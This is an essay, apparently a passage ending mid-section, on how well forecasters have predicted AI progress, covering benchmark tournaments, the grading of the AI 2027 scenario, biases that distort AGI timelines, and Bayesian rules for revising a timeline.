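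Google's Minerva model raised the best MATH score from about 7% to 50.3% on the day the forecasting question closed. If it had come out a day later, the forecast of 12.7% would have been too high instead of too low.

Hypermind's software also limited how wide a distribution forecasters could enter, but this can't be the whole explanation. Steinhardt had separately paid Samotsvety, a respected forecasting group, for a MATH forecast without that limit, and the 2022 result was already at about the 75th percentile of the group's forecast for 2026.

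Steinhardt registered his own forecasts for the second year in July 2022. The June 2023 results fell at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th percentile of his forecast for MMLU. The Metaculus crowd did slightly better, but Hypermind's forecasters again missed badly on MMLU. Steinhardt's *AI Forecasting Two Years In* (2023) also covers the 2022 tournament, and ranks its AI experts above its superforecasters but below Metaculus. That ranking was provisional because the tournament had asked about 2024, so he had to use Metaculus's newer forecasts in place of the results. In the tournament's first round, the superforecasters' 95th percentile for MATH in 2024 was 55%, only about five points above what Minerva had just achieved. Steinhardt thinks they had failed to take Minerva into account, whereas the AI experts may simply have heard about it in time.

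### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasts for 2025 were much better on benchmarks. The AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress, asked 421 people around the start of 2025 to predict several year-end results. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the median answers with the outcomes. For RE-Bench, SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath, the starting values below are those Epoch lists after the results of OpenAI's o3 model. Some forecasters seem to have used an older starting value of 55% for SWE-bench Verified.

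| Measure | Start | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench: machine-learning research tasks (human expert baseline = 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified: fixing real software problems | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench: cybersecurity contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld: simple computer use | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics | 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
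| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or advancing technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

These forecasters were an unusual group. Half expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030, and most had found the survey through the AI Digest's newsletter or its posts on X. They were also forecasting only a year ahead. Either the makeup of the group or the short horizon could explain why their benchmark forecasts were more accurate than those of the 2022 participants. Their forecast of 88% on SWE-bench Verified was too high, exceeding even the share of problems that at least one of the models Epoch tested had solved.

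Even this group underestimated revenue by almost half. Part of the error arose because the survey used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024 in its starting figure. Epoch AI estimates that the true total at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would give at most $19.2 billion from that base, but it grew by a factor of about 4.8.

The survey also asked about the risk levels that OpenAI assigns to its own models. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that the level for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons would rise from medium to high during 2025. It did rise. Many respondents had argued that AI would struggle to invent new threats, but OpenAI's definition of high risk also counted giving meaningful help to people with basic training, which these respondents had thought unlikely.

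The Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel has underestimated progress, as earlier forecasts did. In late 2025, its median expert predicted that the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems, would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

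The test had only 15 problems, so the experts' apparent four-year error is less dramatic than it looks. A reader commented under the Institute's post that the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, and that together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five. The experts had forecast the equivalent of about two problems for 2026 and five for 2030, so a few lucky solutions could account for much of the error.

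In April and May 2026 the panel forecast METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate. The longest time horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. For the end of 2026, the median expert predicted 3.4 hours and the median superforecaster 3.5, which implies a doubling about every seven months. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that this was already within the range of the median predictions, with more than seven months of the year left. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) similarly reports that its author's mid-January prediction of the year's time horizon at a 50% success rate already seemed clearly too conservative by early March.

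### Grading *AI 2027*

Most of these studies compare one number with one result. The AI Futures Project made a broader comparison, measuring how fast real-world progress was relative to its own scenario, *AI 2027*, published in April 2025. A pace of 1 means that progress matches the scenario. At a pace of 0.5, progress is half as fast, so an event that the scenario placed 20 months after publication would take 40 months to arrive.

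By early 2026 the quantitative measures were at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace, according to the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026). The individual measures varied widely:

- The scenario had the best score on SWE-bench Verified rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. It reached 74.5%, about a fifth of the predicted gain.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
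- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion by October 2025, about four months late.
- METR's time horizon rose at 1.04 times the pace of a central path from the group's model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve it originally published, which contained an error.

The overall figure of 65% depends on how one combines the predictions. Seven of the 15 concerned computing power, so the group averaged by category to keep that subject from dominating. This is sensible, since most of the group's uncertainty concerns what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. But a simple average of all 15 predictions gives 75%, and their median is 84%.

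In August 2026 the group graded the scenario again and found that progress was running at 70–90% of the scenario's pace, with Kokotajlo using about 75%. This figure is not directly comparable with the earlier 65%, because the group had dropped the predictions whose dates had passed, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores, where progress had been especially slow. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) puts an Automated Coder in mid-2027 if progress stays at 75% of the scenario's pace, and in early 2028 if it stays at 60%.

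The descriptive parts of the scenario had mixed results too. The group judged that the passage on coding automation in early 2026 held up very well. But the scenario gave the leading company a three-to-nine-month lead, and in early 2026 the group thought the real lead was two months at most. In the scenario, the Chinese government also merges the country's AI projects by mid-2026, but the group sees no sign of this. The scenario's largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which hardly changed in the survey the group had chosen to measure it.

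The authors graded their own work, although they published a spreadsheet of the predictions and results. A pace below 1 also doesn't show that their probabilities were wrong, because they had set the scenario earlier than their median dates.

### Where forecasts ran ahead of events

Forecasts of AI's usefulness have often been too high, whereas forecasts of benchmark scores have tended to be too low. In 2025 METR ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers completed some tasks with AI tools and others without. Economics experts had predicted that the tools would cut completion times by 39%, and machine learning experts had predicted 38%. The programmers took 19% longer with AI. That result applies to the tools of early 2025, and METR's later work found a modest speed-up.

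Predictions about whole occupations and industries have missed by more. In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists, because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Ten years later, hospitals still employ and train them. Elon Musk said in 2019 that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla carried its first paying robotaxi passengers in 2025, with an employee in each car. Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted what is now called AGI in 1965, writing that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do.

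People remember these predictions because they failed, so they are poor evidence of how often such predictions fail. The State of AI Report has a less selective record because it grades every prediction it publishes. Of the 69 predictions it made from 2018 to 2025, it counts 33 as correct, 13 as partly correct and 23 as wrong. It gave no probabilities, so nobody can tell whether getting 48% right is a good result, since forecasters can raise their hit rate by making safer predictions.

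Leopold Aschenbrenner's 2024 essay *Situational Awareness* predicted AGI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), written by a reader, rated three of the essay's main predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to grade, and one, that open-source models would fade, as clearly wrong.

Even forecasters who expected rapid progress greatly underestimated AI revenue, which is a large exception to the pattern of people underestimating what AI can do and overestimating what it will change. It may be more useful to distinguish outcomes that require organizations such as hospitals or car makers to change how they work from those that don't, such as scores on a published test or sales of an existing product, which can grow quickly. But this explanation comes after the fact and rests on a handful of cases.

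### How much the scores can settle

The forecasters' errors on AI benchmarks are not independent. Both groups were surprised by the four outcomes in the 2022 tournament, but possibly by one development rather than four, because better language models contributed to all of them. If the outcomes had been unrelated, the chance of all four happening would have been 0.2% based on the experts' probabilities and 0.003% based on the superforecasters'. If the outcomes were as closely linked as the probabilities allow, the chance would still have been only 8.6% for the experts and 2.3% for the superforecasters, the lowest probability each group gave to any single outcome.

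Benchmarks also differ from the events that planners care about. Epoch AI notes that RE-Bench tasks come with quick, clear feedback, unlike real AI research, which involves millions of lines of code. Two people can therefore agree about next year's scores but disagree by decades about when AGI will arrive. In the 2025 survey, people who expected machines to outperform human workers at every task by 2030 were about as accurate overall as people who expected it later, so accuracy gave no reason to prefer either group's timeline.

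Benchmarks also don't last long enough to support a long track record. Sarma and colleagues observe that scores on leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, and some models have been trained on the test questions. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) identifies a similar problem for forecasts of catastrophe, where feedback comes slowly and good short-term proxies for long-run outcomes are hard to find.

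Forecasters can partly test a long-range model before its final date arrives by checking its inputs. A reader's comment under *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* quotes the blogger Scott Alexander's review of Cotra's 2020 model. She came close on how much companies would spend and how much computing power a dollar would buy. But she assumed that better algorithms would make training 30% more efficient each year, and Alexander puts the actual figure at 200%. Over five years, 30% a year multiplies efficiency by about 4, and 200% by about 240. If Alexander's estimate is right, that error alone was large enough to make her dates much too late. Checking inputs can expose such an error, but it can't show whether the model was right to connect computing power to advanced AI at all.

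The tournament's next large group of answers will come in 2030. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he affirms it, the result will favour the experts by a factor of nine. If he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by a factor of only about 1.09 (0.99/0.91), which would hardly help in deciding which group to trust about later dates.

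## Biases that shift and narrow personal timelines

A person's AI timeline depends partly on evidence about AI and partly on mental habits unrelated to AI. Psychologists have measured many of these habits with trivia questions, student deadlines and savings problems, but only a few with forecasts of AI, so for most of them the direction of the error is clearer than its size.

### How the question is worded

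The best evidence on biases in AI forecasts concerns the wording of questions. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports a 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. Some respondents estimated how many years it would take for high-level machine intelligence to become 10%, 50% and 90% likely. Others estimated the probability that it would exist within certain numbers of years. The first question put the 50% point 17 years away, in 2040, while the second put it 34 years away, in 2057. The researchers assigned the two versions at random, so the wording almost certainly caused the difference. The widely quoted date of 2047 combines both sets of answers.

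The raw answers differ by as much, so the statistical processing didn't create the gap. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reports that when respondents were asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance of arrival, the median answer was 20 years. When they were asked how likely arrival was within 20 years, the median answer was only 30%, and it reached 50% only for arrival within 40 years. Nobody has established why the answers differ. The survey asked about 10, 20 and 40 years, and respondents may have taken these as a hint about the plausible range.

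An even larger gap separates the forecast dates for high-level machine intelligence, which concerns every *task*, and full automation of labour, which concerns every *occupation*. These are almost the same event, since occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together.

| Survey round | 50% chance: all tasks | 50% chance: all occupations | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
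| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| December 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

Grace and colleagues give the dates for the first three rounds, and Portfolio gives those for the fourth, which appeared only in September 2026. Both groups were told in the survey to "think feasibility, not adoption", so the slow economic deployment that Sarma and colleagues mention can't explain the gap unless respondents ignored the instruction.

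The questions also differed in other ways. Before giving a date for the automation of all occupations, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, then named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about one of the hardest jobs to automate will probably give a later date. Only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

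Adamczewski combined the answers about tasks and occupations and got a median of 2073, with a 20% chance by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. He is only moderately confident that combining them is an improvement. He also found that other writers report the date for tasks far more often than the one for occupations, so most people who have heard of the survey know only its earlier date.

An easier definition of advanced AI doesn't always lead survey respondents to predict earlier dates. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a 2019 survey with a much easier threshold than Grace's, which required machines to beat the median paid worker at more than 90% of economically relevant tasks. Its 50% date was 2060, almost the same as Grace's dates for every task in 2016 and 2022. In October 2026, Cybernews asked 103 researchers about AI that handles a wide range of intellectual work at least as well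 as a well-trained person. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, 22.3% said it already existed and another 24.3% expected it within two years. The sample was small and almost two years had passed since Grace's latest round, so the looser definition may explain only part of the difference.

A survey's wording can also mislead its readers. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of panellists would say in 2030 that AI most closely matched a "rapid" progress scenario, and the average answer was 23%. According to a comment under the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as the probability of the rapid scenario and later corrected it. An expert who expects 23% of colleagues to choose that scenario may personally think it very unlikely.

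### Dates at a convenient distance

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala, 2012) analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third put it 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and predictions that had already failed showed the same pattern. A date about 20 years away is close enough to attract interest and funding, but far enough that few people will hold the predictor to it. A bias toward such dates would make the forecast move later as time passes. It would also make the forecast too early for someone whose evidence pointed to 50 years and too late for someone whose evidence pointed to five.

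Other forecasts fit this pattern less well. *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019) recounts that when Donald Michie polled a lecture audience in 1972, most people expected something like human-level AI to take at least 50 years. The median forecasts for all tasks in Grace's four surveys were 45, 37, 24 and 18 years away. The last two fall within or close to Armstrong and Sotala's range, but if forecasters always said "20 years", the distance would have stayed constant. Forethought reproduces Metaculus forecasts that fell even more sharply, from about 50 years to about five within five years.

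A related claim, the Maes-Garreau law, is that people predict an exciting technology will arrive just before the end of their own lives, so that they can still hope to benefit. The writer Kevin Kelly named it in 2007 after the computer scientist Pattie Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau. If it were true, a 40-year-old would tend to predict AI in about 40 years, and a 65-year-old in about 20. Armstrong and Sotala compared predicted dates with the predictors' life expectancies and found that the dates did not cluster near the end of the predictors' expected lives. Someone's hope of living to see AGI may still influence their forecast, but this dataset gives no reason to correct for age.

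Armstrong and Sotala had reported that experts' predictions looked like those of non-experts. Grace later found, and they agreed, that this result came from misreading a column in the dataset's spreadsheet, which recorded whether a prediction relied on expert authority, not whether the person who made it was an expert. The error doesn't affect the clustering. Public statements are also an unrepresentative sample, because someone who expects AGI in 150 years has little reason to announce it. Grace and her colleagues estimated that this makes the median public prediction less than a decade earlier than the median survey answer.

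### Intervals that are too narrow

Overconfidence narrows a distribution without necessarily moving its centre. Itzhak Ben-David, John Graham and Campbell Harvey collected more than 13,000 stock-market forecasts from American finance executives, whose 80% intervals contained the actual return only 36% of the time. Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman found in 2004 that people's intervals for factual questions were sometimes only 40% as wide as they should have been. If someone's 80% interval for AGI ran from 2029 to 2045 and was too narrow by the same proportion, it should span 40 years instead of 16.

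The benchmark forecasts for 2022 and 2023 showed that AI forecasters can make this error too. Forecasts of AGI haven't been scored, but the answers in the 2023 survey suggest that many researchers are overconfident. Adamczewski estimates that a quarter of the respondents put the chance of full automation by 2048 below 1%, while another quarter put it above 60%. If full automation arrives by then, the first group will have dismissed it as almost impossible. Nobody answered a question about 2048, so he derived these figures from curves fitted to each person's answers.

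People who publish a whole distribution tend to be more cautious. Ord points out in the Forethought essay that every leading estimate Epoch AI collected in 2023 had an 80% interval at least 50 years wide, so the forecasters weren't claiming to know the decade, though their intervals may still be wrong.

### Straight lines and endless curves

People often underestimate compound growth. When Matthew Levy and Joshua Tasoff tested a representative sample of Americans on savings problems, about a third of them answered as if interest didn't compound at all. Someone who thinks about AI progress this way will expect advances later than they arrive.

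Suppose AI can complete tasks that take a person one hour, up from 15 minutes a year ago. The task length has doubled twice in a year. If that rate continues, AI will reach month-long tasks, about 160 working hours, after another 7.3 doublings, in less than four years. Someone who instead adds 45 minutes a year would conclude that month-long tasks are 212 years away.

But this bias probably doesn't explain why many AI researchers give late dates. Grace and colleagues asked respondents how far their own area had come towards human-level performance since they started working in it, then extended each person's average pace in a straight line. The median result was 19 years, shorter than the 24 years respondents gave when asked directly about all tasks. 60% of respondents also said that progress had been faster in the second half of their time in the field, so they seem to have noticed the acceleration.

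The opposite mistake is to extend an exponential curve indefinitely. In July 2026, Ord listed 14 mistakes he often sees people make about timelines, including assuming that the current benchmark is the last one AI needs to master, extending a trend without knowing where it has to end, and assuming that spending and computing power will keep growing at the same rate. Not knowing where the trend has to end matters much more when growth slows down. In the example above, suppose AGI requires 10,000-hour tasks, about five years of work, instead of 160-hour tasks. At the same rate of growth, that adds only three years. But if each doubling takes twelve months instead of six, the wait becomes more than 13 years.

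### Builders who underestimate the work

The planning fallacy is the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take, even when similar projects have run late. In 1994, Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross asked psychology students when they would finish their theses. The students expected to need 34 days on average and took about 55. Even when asked to assume that everything would go as badly as possible, they predicted an average of 49 days. In another of their studies, people who predicted someone else's completion time didn't show the same optimism. People planning their own work imagine the steps to completion and give too little weight to their past delays.

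The planning fallacy would lead people who build AI to expect it too early. As Forethought notes, Dario Amodei wrote in January 2025 that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. That period isn't over, and he could be right. Company leaders also have commercial reasons to announce early dates, so if AI arrived late, we still wouldn't know whether they had fooled themselves or oversold the technology. No study of AGI forecasts has separated the planning fallacy from self-deception or overselling.

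An overrun of ordinary size would also be too small to explain disagreements of several decades. A 2003 review by Kjetil Moløkken and Magne Jørgensen found that software projects overran their estimated effort by 30–40% on average. A similar overrun would stretch a five-year forecast to about seven years. Some of the other mistakes on Ord's list could cause much larger errors, because they can lead people to leave out whole stages of the work. He thinks people treat AI research as just programming, or as a series of small improvements to existing designs, and forget that it may need new ideas. He also thinks they confuse intelligence with capability. He compares a newly built superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who still lacks experience of the job, and thinks that gaining this experience could take from six months to 20 years, depending on the job.

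### Who becomes an expert, and whom experts copy

People who think AGI is near have more reason to work on it, so a group of AGI specialists will tend to give early dates whatever the evidence. In an influential 2012–2013 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, the median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2040. According to *Forecasting Transformative AI*, the groups working on AGI gave the earliest answers. Toby Walsh notes in *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) that 72 of the 170 respondents came from a conference on AGI, while only 29 were among the most cited researchers in AI.

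Grace's surveys avoid this problem by inviting everyone who has recently published at certain conferences or in a leading journal. In 2023 most groups responded at similar rates, which is some evidence that people with strong views weren't much more likely to answer. But selecting people by where they publish introduces another bias, because the leading AI companies now publish less. Portfolio reports that their researchers are probably underrepresented in the December 2024 round, which had 1,580 usable responses and a response rate of about 10%. If those researchers expect AGI sooner than academics do, the survey's dates are later than the whole field's would be. We can't tell from the survey whether the company researchers are better informed or more prone to the planning fallacy.

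Forecasts differ by background even among researchers who publish in the same places. In every survey round from 2016 to 2023, those with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected high-level machine intelligence significantly sooner than those with one from North America. In the 2016 round, which Grace and her team reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the 50% date was 30 years away for the Asian group and 74 for the North American group. It's hard to see what technical evidence could explain a 44-year gap. The views of teachers and colleagues seem a more likely cause, though the surveys didn't test this.

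Copying makes a group's forecasts more alike, but not necessarily more accurate. In a 2011 experiment by Jan Lorenz and three colleagues, people answered factual questions several times, and some could see other participants' estimates between rounds. Those who could see them gave increasingly similar answers and became more confident, but their average was no more accurate. The same could happen among AI forecasters who read one another's posts, and copying can make their predicted dates earlier or later, depending on who speaks first. Grace's 2016 survey could have influenced many people, since it was the 16th most discussed paper in the world in 2017, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

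Asking a chatbot for a second opinion doesn't avoid the problem. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 language models Grace's question about the chance that AI will cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The models' figure of 10% matches the median of her newest survey, and Kauk warns that their answers probably reflect published expert polls. He didn't ask when AI milestones will arrive, but published forecasts of those dates are in the training data too.

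Correcting most of the 14 mistakes on Ord's list would make a timeline later. The list leans this way because he often talks to colleagues who he thinks are too sure that AGI is close. But he believes governments make the bigger mistake by paying too little attention to the possibility that it arrives early. A civil servant who applied his list without knowing this might correct in the wrong direction.

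### Impressive new releases

People judge an event as more likely when examples come easily to mind. In a 1978 study, Sarah Lichtenstein and colleagues found that Americans thought tornadoes killed more people than asthma, although asthma killed about 20 times as many. A striking new AI model could similarly make AGI seem closer than the evidence warrants, while a few disappointing releases could make it seem further away.

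The best natural test comes from Grace's 2022 and 2023 surveys, because ChatGPT was released between them. The date by which researchers gave AI a 50% chance of being able to do all tasks moved 13 years earlier, after moving only one year between 2016 and 2022. The 2023 survey covered six publication venues instead of two, but researchers from the new venues had similar opinions, so the change in the sample doesn't explain the shift. For 32 specific tasks in both surveys, such as folding laundry, the expected dates moved only one year earlier on average, and 11 of them moved later. If researchers had simply learned that AI was improving faster, we might expect the dates for individual tasks to have moved more.

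The contrast is weaker than it looks, because most individual tasks were only a few years away to begin with. A task expected in 2032 would have been ten years away in the 2022 survey. If its date moved to 2031 in the 2023 survey, it would then have been eight years away, a 20% shorter wait. For all tasks together, the wait shrank by 35%, from 37 years to 24. Researchers may also have had a good reason to move the overall date further, since ChatGPT showed that a single system could handle many kinds of work. In the next survey, in December 2024, the date moved another five years earlier. This suggests the 2023 result wasn't just brief excitement, though there were new releases in that period too.

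Ord's list also includes trusting a model because it seems impressive on the surface. He finds current models useful, but expects at least one blatant error in an hour of conversation, and others that only a specialist would notice. Someone who tests a new model mainly on subjects they don't know well will tend to overrate it.

### Feeling faster with AI

People can misjudge AI even when they use it every day in their own field. The developers in METR's 2025 trial expected AI to cut their working time by 24%. They took 19% longer with it, but afterward they still believed it had cut their time by 20%. The trial had only 16 developers, who worked on 246 tasks in projects they knew well, so the true slowdown could plausibly have been from 2% to 39%.

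METR began a larger experiment with newer tools in August 2025. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI, and newly recruited developers about 4% less, although neither result ruled out no effect. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had kept some tasks out of the experiment because they didn't want to do them without AI. The real savings are therefore probably larger, but the first trial still shows that programmers' impressions of the time AI saves them can be wrong by about 40 percentage points.

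Of the biases here, this one has the most direct evidence from AI, though no study has measured its effect on anyone's timeline. It would make timelines too early when forecasters rely on reports of how much AI speeds up research. In the AI Futures Project's simple formula, with a doubling time of five months, mistaking a current speed-up of 1.04 for 1.2 makes the forecast date for the Automated Coder almost a year too early.

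### What reduces these errors

Training is the remedy with the best evidence. Welton Chang and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned some participants in a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament to a course of less than an hour on base rates, averaging different estimates and common biases. In each year, the trained forecasters were 6–11% more accurate than the untrained ones. But most of the questions had answers within a year, and nobody knows whether the benefit extends to forecasts decades ahead.

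Training can also widen intervals. In 1969 Marc Alpert and Howard Raiffa asked students for ranges that should miss the true answer only 2% of the time, and the ranges missed it 34% of the time. After the students saw their results and practised again, the figure fell to 19%, so their ranges were still far too narrow. Uriel Haran, Don Moore and Carey Morewedge found in 2010 that people also produced much better intervals when they divided 100% among all the possible ranges of values than when they gave an interval directly. For AI timelines, this means assigning a probability to every period, including "after 2100" and "never".

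Base rates help with the planning fallacy only if people apply them to the task at hand. Buehler and his colleagues asked some students to recall how long similar assignments had taken them and then explain how that experience applied to the current one. About 60% of these students finished by the date they predicted, compared with about 30% of students given no such instructions. Students who only recalled their past experience did little better than those given no instructions. AGI has no close precedent, so the exercise would work better for parts of an AGI forecast that do, such as how long a company takes to build a data centre or a hospital takes to adopt new software.

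Considering the opposite means assuming that one's first answer is wrong and looking for reasons why. Stefan Herzog and Ralph Hertwig tested this in 2009 with the dates of historical events. Participants made an estimate, imagined that it was wrong and made another. Averaging the two estimates reduced error by about 4%, while guessing twice without this step and averaging gave almost no improvement. Averaging with another person's estimate helped about twice as much as considering the opposite. Someone whose median for AGI is 2030 could suppose that it still hasn't arrived in 2045 and write down the most likely reasons, and someone with a median of 2060 could do the same for an arrival in 2029.

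A dated note of a forecaster's probabilities, definition and reasons prevents false memories of the forecast. Baruch Fischhoff and Ruth Beyth asked students to estimate the chances of various outcomes before President Nixon's visits to China and the Soviet Union in 1972. For outcomes they believed had occurred, most students later remembered giving higher probabilities than they had. Dated notes are also necessary for the kind of feedback that helped Alpert and Raiffa's students, although there is little evidence that keeping notes alone improves accuracy.

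## How to revise a timeline when evidence arrives or nothing happens

Someone with a probability distribution over when AGI will arrive has to decide how much to revise it when a striking result comes out and when a year passes without AGI. The same rule covers both cases, because the absence of AGI is also evidence.

### Bayes' rule in odds form

Odds compare the chance that a claim is true with the chance that it is false, so a probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3. Bayes' rule gives the new odds:

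odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio.

The likelihood ratio is the chance of seeing the evidence if the claim is true, divided by the chance of seeing it if the claim is false.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 25% chance of AGI by 2035. Within a year, an AI system completes a month-long software project without help. She thinks this had a 60% chance if AGI is coming by 2035 and a 15% chance if it isn't, so the likelihood ratio is 4. Her odds rise from 1:3 to 4:3, and her probability rises to 57%. If the year had ended without such a system, the ratio would have been 40/85, and her probability would have fallen to about 14%.

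An impressive result can have a likelihood ratio close to 1. If a new benchmark record was 95% likely if AGI arrives by 2035 and 90% likely if it doesn't, a forecaster who gave AGI by 2035 a 25% chance should raise that to only 26% after seeing the record.

People tend to misjudge the size of these changes. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) found, in an experiment and in data from betting and financial markets, that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. The paper didn't study AI forecasts, but much AI news is weak evidence about AGI. Someone who follows it daily may therefore overreact to most of it, especially to vivid releases, and still revise their timeline too little when something important happens.

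### A year without AGI

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster thinks the world is equally likely to be fast or slow. In a fast world, AGI has a 30% chance of arriving each year until it does. In a slow world, the chance is 3%. Her median arrival date is about 5.3 years away.

Three years then pass without AGI. The chance of that was 0.7³, or 34%, in the fast world and 0.97³, or 91%, in the slow one. Her probability that she is in the fast world therefore falls to 34/(34 + 91), or 27%.

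| | End of 2026 | End of 2029, no AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the fast world | 50% | 27% |
| Wait until the median | 5.3 years | 12.5 years |
| Median date | Spring 2032 | Mid-2042 |
| Chance of AGI by the end of 2035 | 60% | 36% |

Her median date for AGI is now ten years later than it was three years ago, although she made no mistake and nothing surprising happened. At the start, she gave a 63% chance that AGI wouldn't arrive by the end of 2029.

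A forecaster's median date for AGI can keep moving later even if she never changes her mind about how likely it is to arrive in any given year. If she is sure that the chance is 10% a year, her median will always be 6.6 years away until AGI arrives. She is right to keep it at that distance, though critics sometimes mock AGI for always being the same number of years in the future.

A forecaster with a full probability distribution can calculate a new median when time passes without AGI and no other evidence has come in. The new median is the date by which the old distribution gave 50% plus half the probability it had assigned to the period that has passed. In early 2026, Kokotajlo gave about 10% to arrival within a year and 35% to the four-year presidential term that contained his median, an average of almost nine percentage points a year. If the year passed without AGI, his new median would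 be his old 55% point, about seven months after his old median.

A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog asked whether another year of data should narrow the project's forecast for the Automated Coder. The reply was that it should on average, but that uncertainty could easily grow if timelines started to look longer, because the remaining probability would then cover more years.

### What should not drift

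The forecaster's probability for a fixed date must obey a stricter rule. It must always equal the average of the probabilities she might hold later, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. At the end of 2026, she gives 60% to AGI by the end of 2035. She also gives a 37% chance that AGI will arrive by the end of 2029, which would raise her probability to 100%, and a 63% chance that it won't, which would lower it to 36%. The weighted average is 60%. If it were 70%, she would already have reason to believe 70%.

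The rule still lets her predict the likely direction of the change. She thinks her probability is more likely to fall than rise, but that a rise would be larger. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a simpler case in *Predictable updating about AI risk* (2023). Someone who is 99% sure who won an election, and is about to read the result in the newspaper, should think they will probably become slightly more confident. The small chance of a very large fall balances the likely small rise.

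The rule also limits how often large increases can happen. Someone should never think there is more than a 50% chance that her probability will double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. Suppose she gives AGI by 2030 a 10% probability but thinks there is a 60% chance that she will later give it at least 20%. The average of her possible later probabilities is then at least 12%, so 10% is too low.

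Carlsmith's main concern is people who can foresee their own change of mind but don't act on it. His essay on the chance of an AI catastrophe gives an example using GPT-6, which was then hypothetical. Suppose someone is 80% sure that GPT-6 will be alarmingly capable. She would put the chance of catastrophe at 50% after seeing that it was, and at 10% after seeing that it wasn't. Her probability today should therefore be 0.8 × 50% + 0.2 × 10%, or 42%. But the danger feels remote, so she guesses that seeing an alarming GPT-6 would raise her estimate only to 20%, and she arrives at 18% overall. Acting on that guess, she might agree that if GPT-6 is alarming, she will sell for $30 a ticket that pays $100 in a catastrophe. She now thinks the ticket would be worth $20 in that case, but when the sale goes ahead she will think it is worth $50.

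Carlsmith thinks he made this mistake himself. He had published a 5% chance of catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% chance that sufficiently advanced AI would exist by then. These figures implied that if he ever faced such AI, he should expect to put the chance of catastrophe at only about 8%, but when he thought about it, he expected to be far more worried.

The same check works for timelines. Suppose a civil servant puts the probability of AGI by 2035 at 20%. If he is 70% sure that next year's models will run small software companies, and knows that seeing this would raise his estimate to 40%, his estimate today should be at least 28% (70% of 40%). He shouldn't adjust in advance for a reaction he expects to be mistaken. Carlsmith compares this to a fear of flying. A nervous passenger who knows he will overestimate the chance of a crash once he is on board shouldn't raise his estimate beforehand.

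Zvi Mowshowitz sees many of the changes that followed METR's November report as overdue. He asks what people had expected METR to find inside Anthropic, given what Anthropic and OpenAI were already saying about their own pace. But Lifland and colleagues call the acceleration very unexpected. People had good reason to doubt companies with a commercial interest in sounding fast, so METR's report did add evidence. Still, anyone who had given the companies' claims a 50% chance of being true should already have moved their timeline about halfway.

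### A test for too much movement

Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, turned the rule about averages into a test that doesn't require knowing what evidence a forecaster saw. They measure movement as the sum of the squared changes in a probability, and uncertainty as *p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at 50% and zero when the forecaster is certain. For someone who follows Bayes' rule, the average movement over many questions should equal the average fall in uncertainty.

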